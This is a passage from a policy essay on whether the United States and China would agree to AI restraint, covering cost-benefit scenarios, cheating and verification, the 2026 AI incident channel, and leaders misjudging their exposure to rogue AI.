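| 2 | More frequent or larger, and sometimes spreading | Small net benefit |
| 3 | Frequent, large and often spreading | Small net cost |
| 4 | Near-catastrophic, with repeated spread between countries | Large net cost |

In scenarios 2 and 3, Jackson assumes that the runner-up in the sprint has costs 5 per cent lower than the winner's. The runner-up eventually pulls ahead in both. In scenario 3, the winner keeps losing money while the runner-up makes a small gain.

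The 5 per cent figure is notional, and it matters so much only because benefits and costs are nearly equal. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year, and costs the winner $95 billion and the runner-up 5 per cent less. The winner nets $5 billion a year and the runner-up $9.75 billion. If the winner started five years earlier, the runner-up would catch up a little over five years after starting. But if the winner's costs were only $20 billion a year, as they might be in scenario 1, the runner-up would need 400 years to catch up.

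Jackson's argument gives reasons to expect both more and less cooperation. If a country expects to do well by adopting AI later, it gives up less by waiting, which lowers A. But good defences lower L, so the country has less reason to press others for restraint.

Jackson expects that if the damage from a leader's AI disaster stayed with the leader, its rivals could quickly gain an advantage from it. They would have no selfish reason to help prevent it. This is most likely when a country's own AI fails and the damage stays inside its borders, but that country can do a lot to protect itself by keeping good fallbacks. Agents that spread across borders give rivals a better reason to cooperate because neither can contain them alone.

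According to Jackson, Scenario 4 is worst for countries that use little AI, because other countries' incidents would harm them and they would have no benefits of their own to offset the harm. Many of these countries have a strong interest in restraint but almost nothing to offer in exchange for it, because they have no advanced AI projects to hold back.

### Would Beijing comply?

Some critics of arms control think China would break an agreement however much it had to lose. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American companies would obey the rules because treaties have legal force in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure China did not comply. They also think a general slowdown would help China because it is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them. They want the United States to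 move as fast as possible and deny China advanced technology.

Cheating would change the calculation. If Y secretly carries on, X may get only the three-percentage-point reduction in risk that the model gives for pausing alone. With $100 billion to lose, X would gain $3 billion from the lower risk but give up at least $4 billion by pausing.

Dodge and Hochberg support their case with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements. Those examples apply less well to rogue AI than to ordinary weapons. Germany's secret rearmament mostly endangered other countries, while a government that secretly trains a dangerous AI could easily be its first victim. High exposure therefore gives China some reason to comply, a point Dodge and Hochberg don't consider. They could reply that this risk won't deter leaders from cheating if they trust their engineers to control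 the system.

Even if China were willing to cooperate, it would have to convince American inspectors that it was complying. Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that enforces visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware.

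AI Frontiers is more hopeful because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity, which intelligence agencies could detect. Both views could be right, since inspectors may be able to find the largest data centres even if they can't tell what a model is for. That would be enough for a limit on very large projects to work, as long as dangerous AI can't be built in smaller ones.

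A warning line is less vulnerable to cheating. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would learn no less than it does now and would have given up very little.

### What the two governments have said

Talks between the United States and China have so far concentrated on measures that require little of either country. By 21 September 2026 their officials had discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that week Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold further talks and create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". They are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name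 for AI.

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said people should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". After the summit, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. His objection was about A, the advantage America would give up, and he said nothing in those remarks about what either country might lose.

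On 10 November Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences on AI. Bessent told CNBC that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

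In these statements, neither government argued that one country was more exposed than the other. Officials have drawn such contrasts about other threats, as Rosenbach did about cyberattacks and Russia's digital ministry did about the CrowdStrike outage, but neither was discussing rogue AI or proposing a bargain. Similarly, Jackson finds that the national AI strategies of the United States and China discuss managing AI risk but hardly ever treat it as a source of national advantage.

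Governments may have good reasons to keep quiet about their exposure. A government that admits it has more to lose invites its rival to ask for more concessions, while boasting of being safe makes its promise of restraint harder to believe. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of how exposed a government privately thinks it is.

### When leaders misjudge their exposure

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that whether leaders agree to restraint depends on how much they believe they would lose. Suppose Y would lose $50 billion but believes it would lose only $10 billion. It will refuse restraint that costs $4 billion, even though the lower risk is worth $5 billion to it. Chinese leaders could make this mistake if they trusted the national firewall too much. American leaders could make it if they assumed that the best engineers would always fix problems quickly.

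Overestimating a danger can also be harmful. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter for stability even when they are wrong. A government that wrongly feared a rival's breakthrough might attack to prevent it.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly recognise how damaging it would be to lose control of AI. They point to opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks, and the safety institutes that followed. But political attention can fade quickly. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, but nineteen months later his government agreed to a warning channel with China.

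The channel could help both governments judge their own exposure more accurately. American officials would learn something useful about their own ports from a report that an agent had stopped a port in Shanghai for three days. Each government would still be tempted to leave out the incidents that revealed most about its weaknesses.
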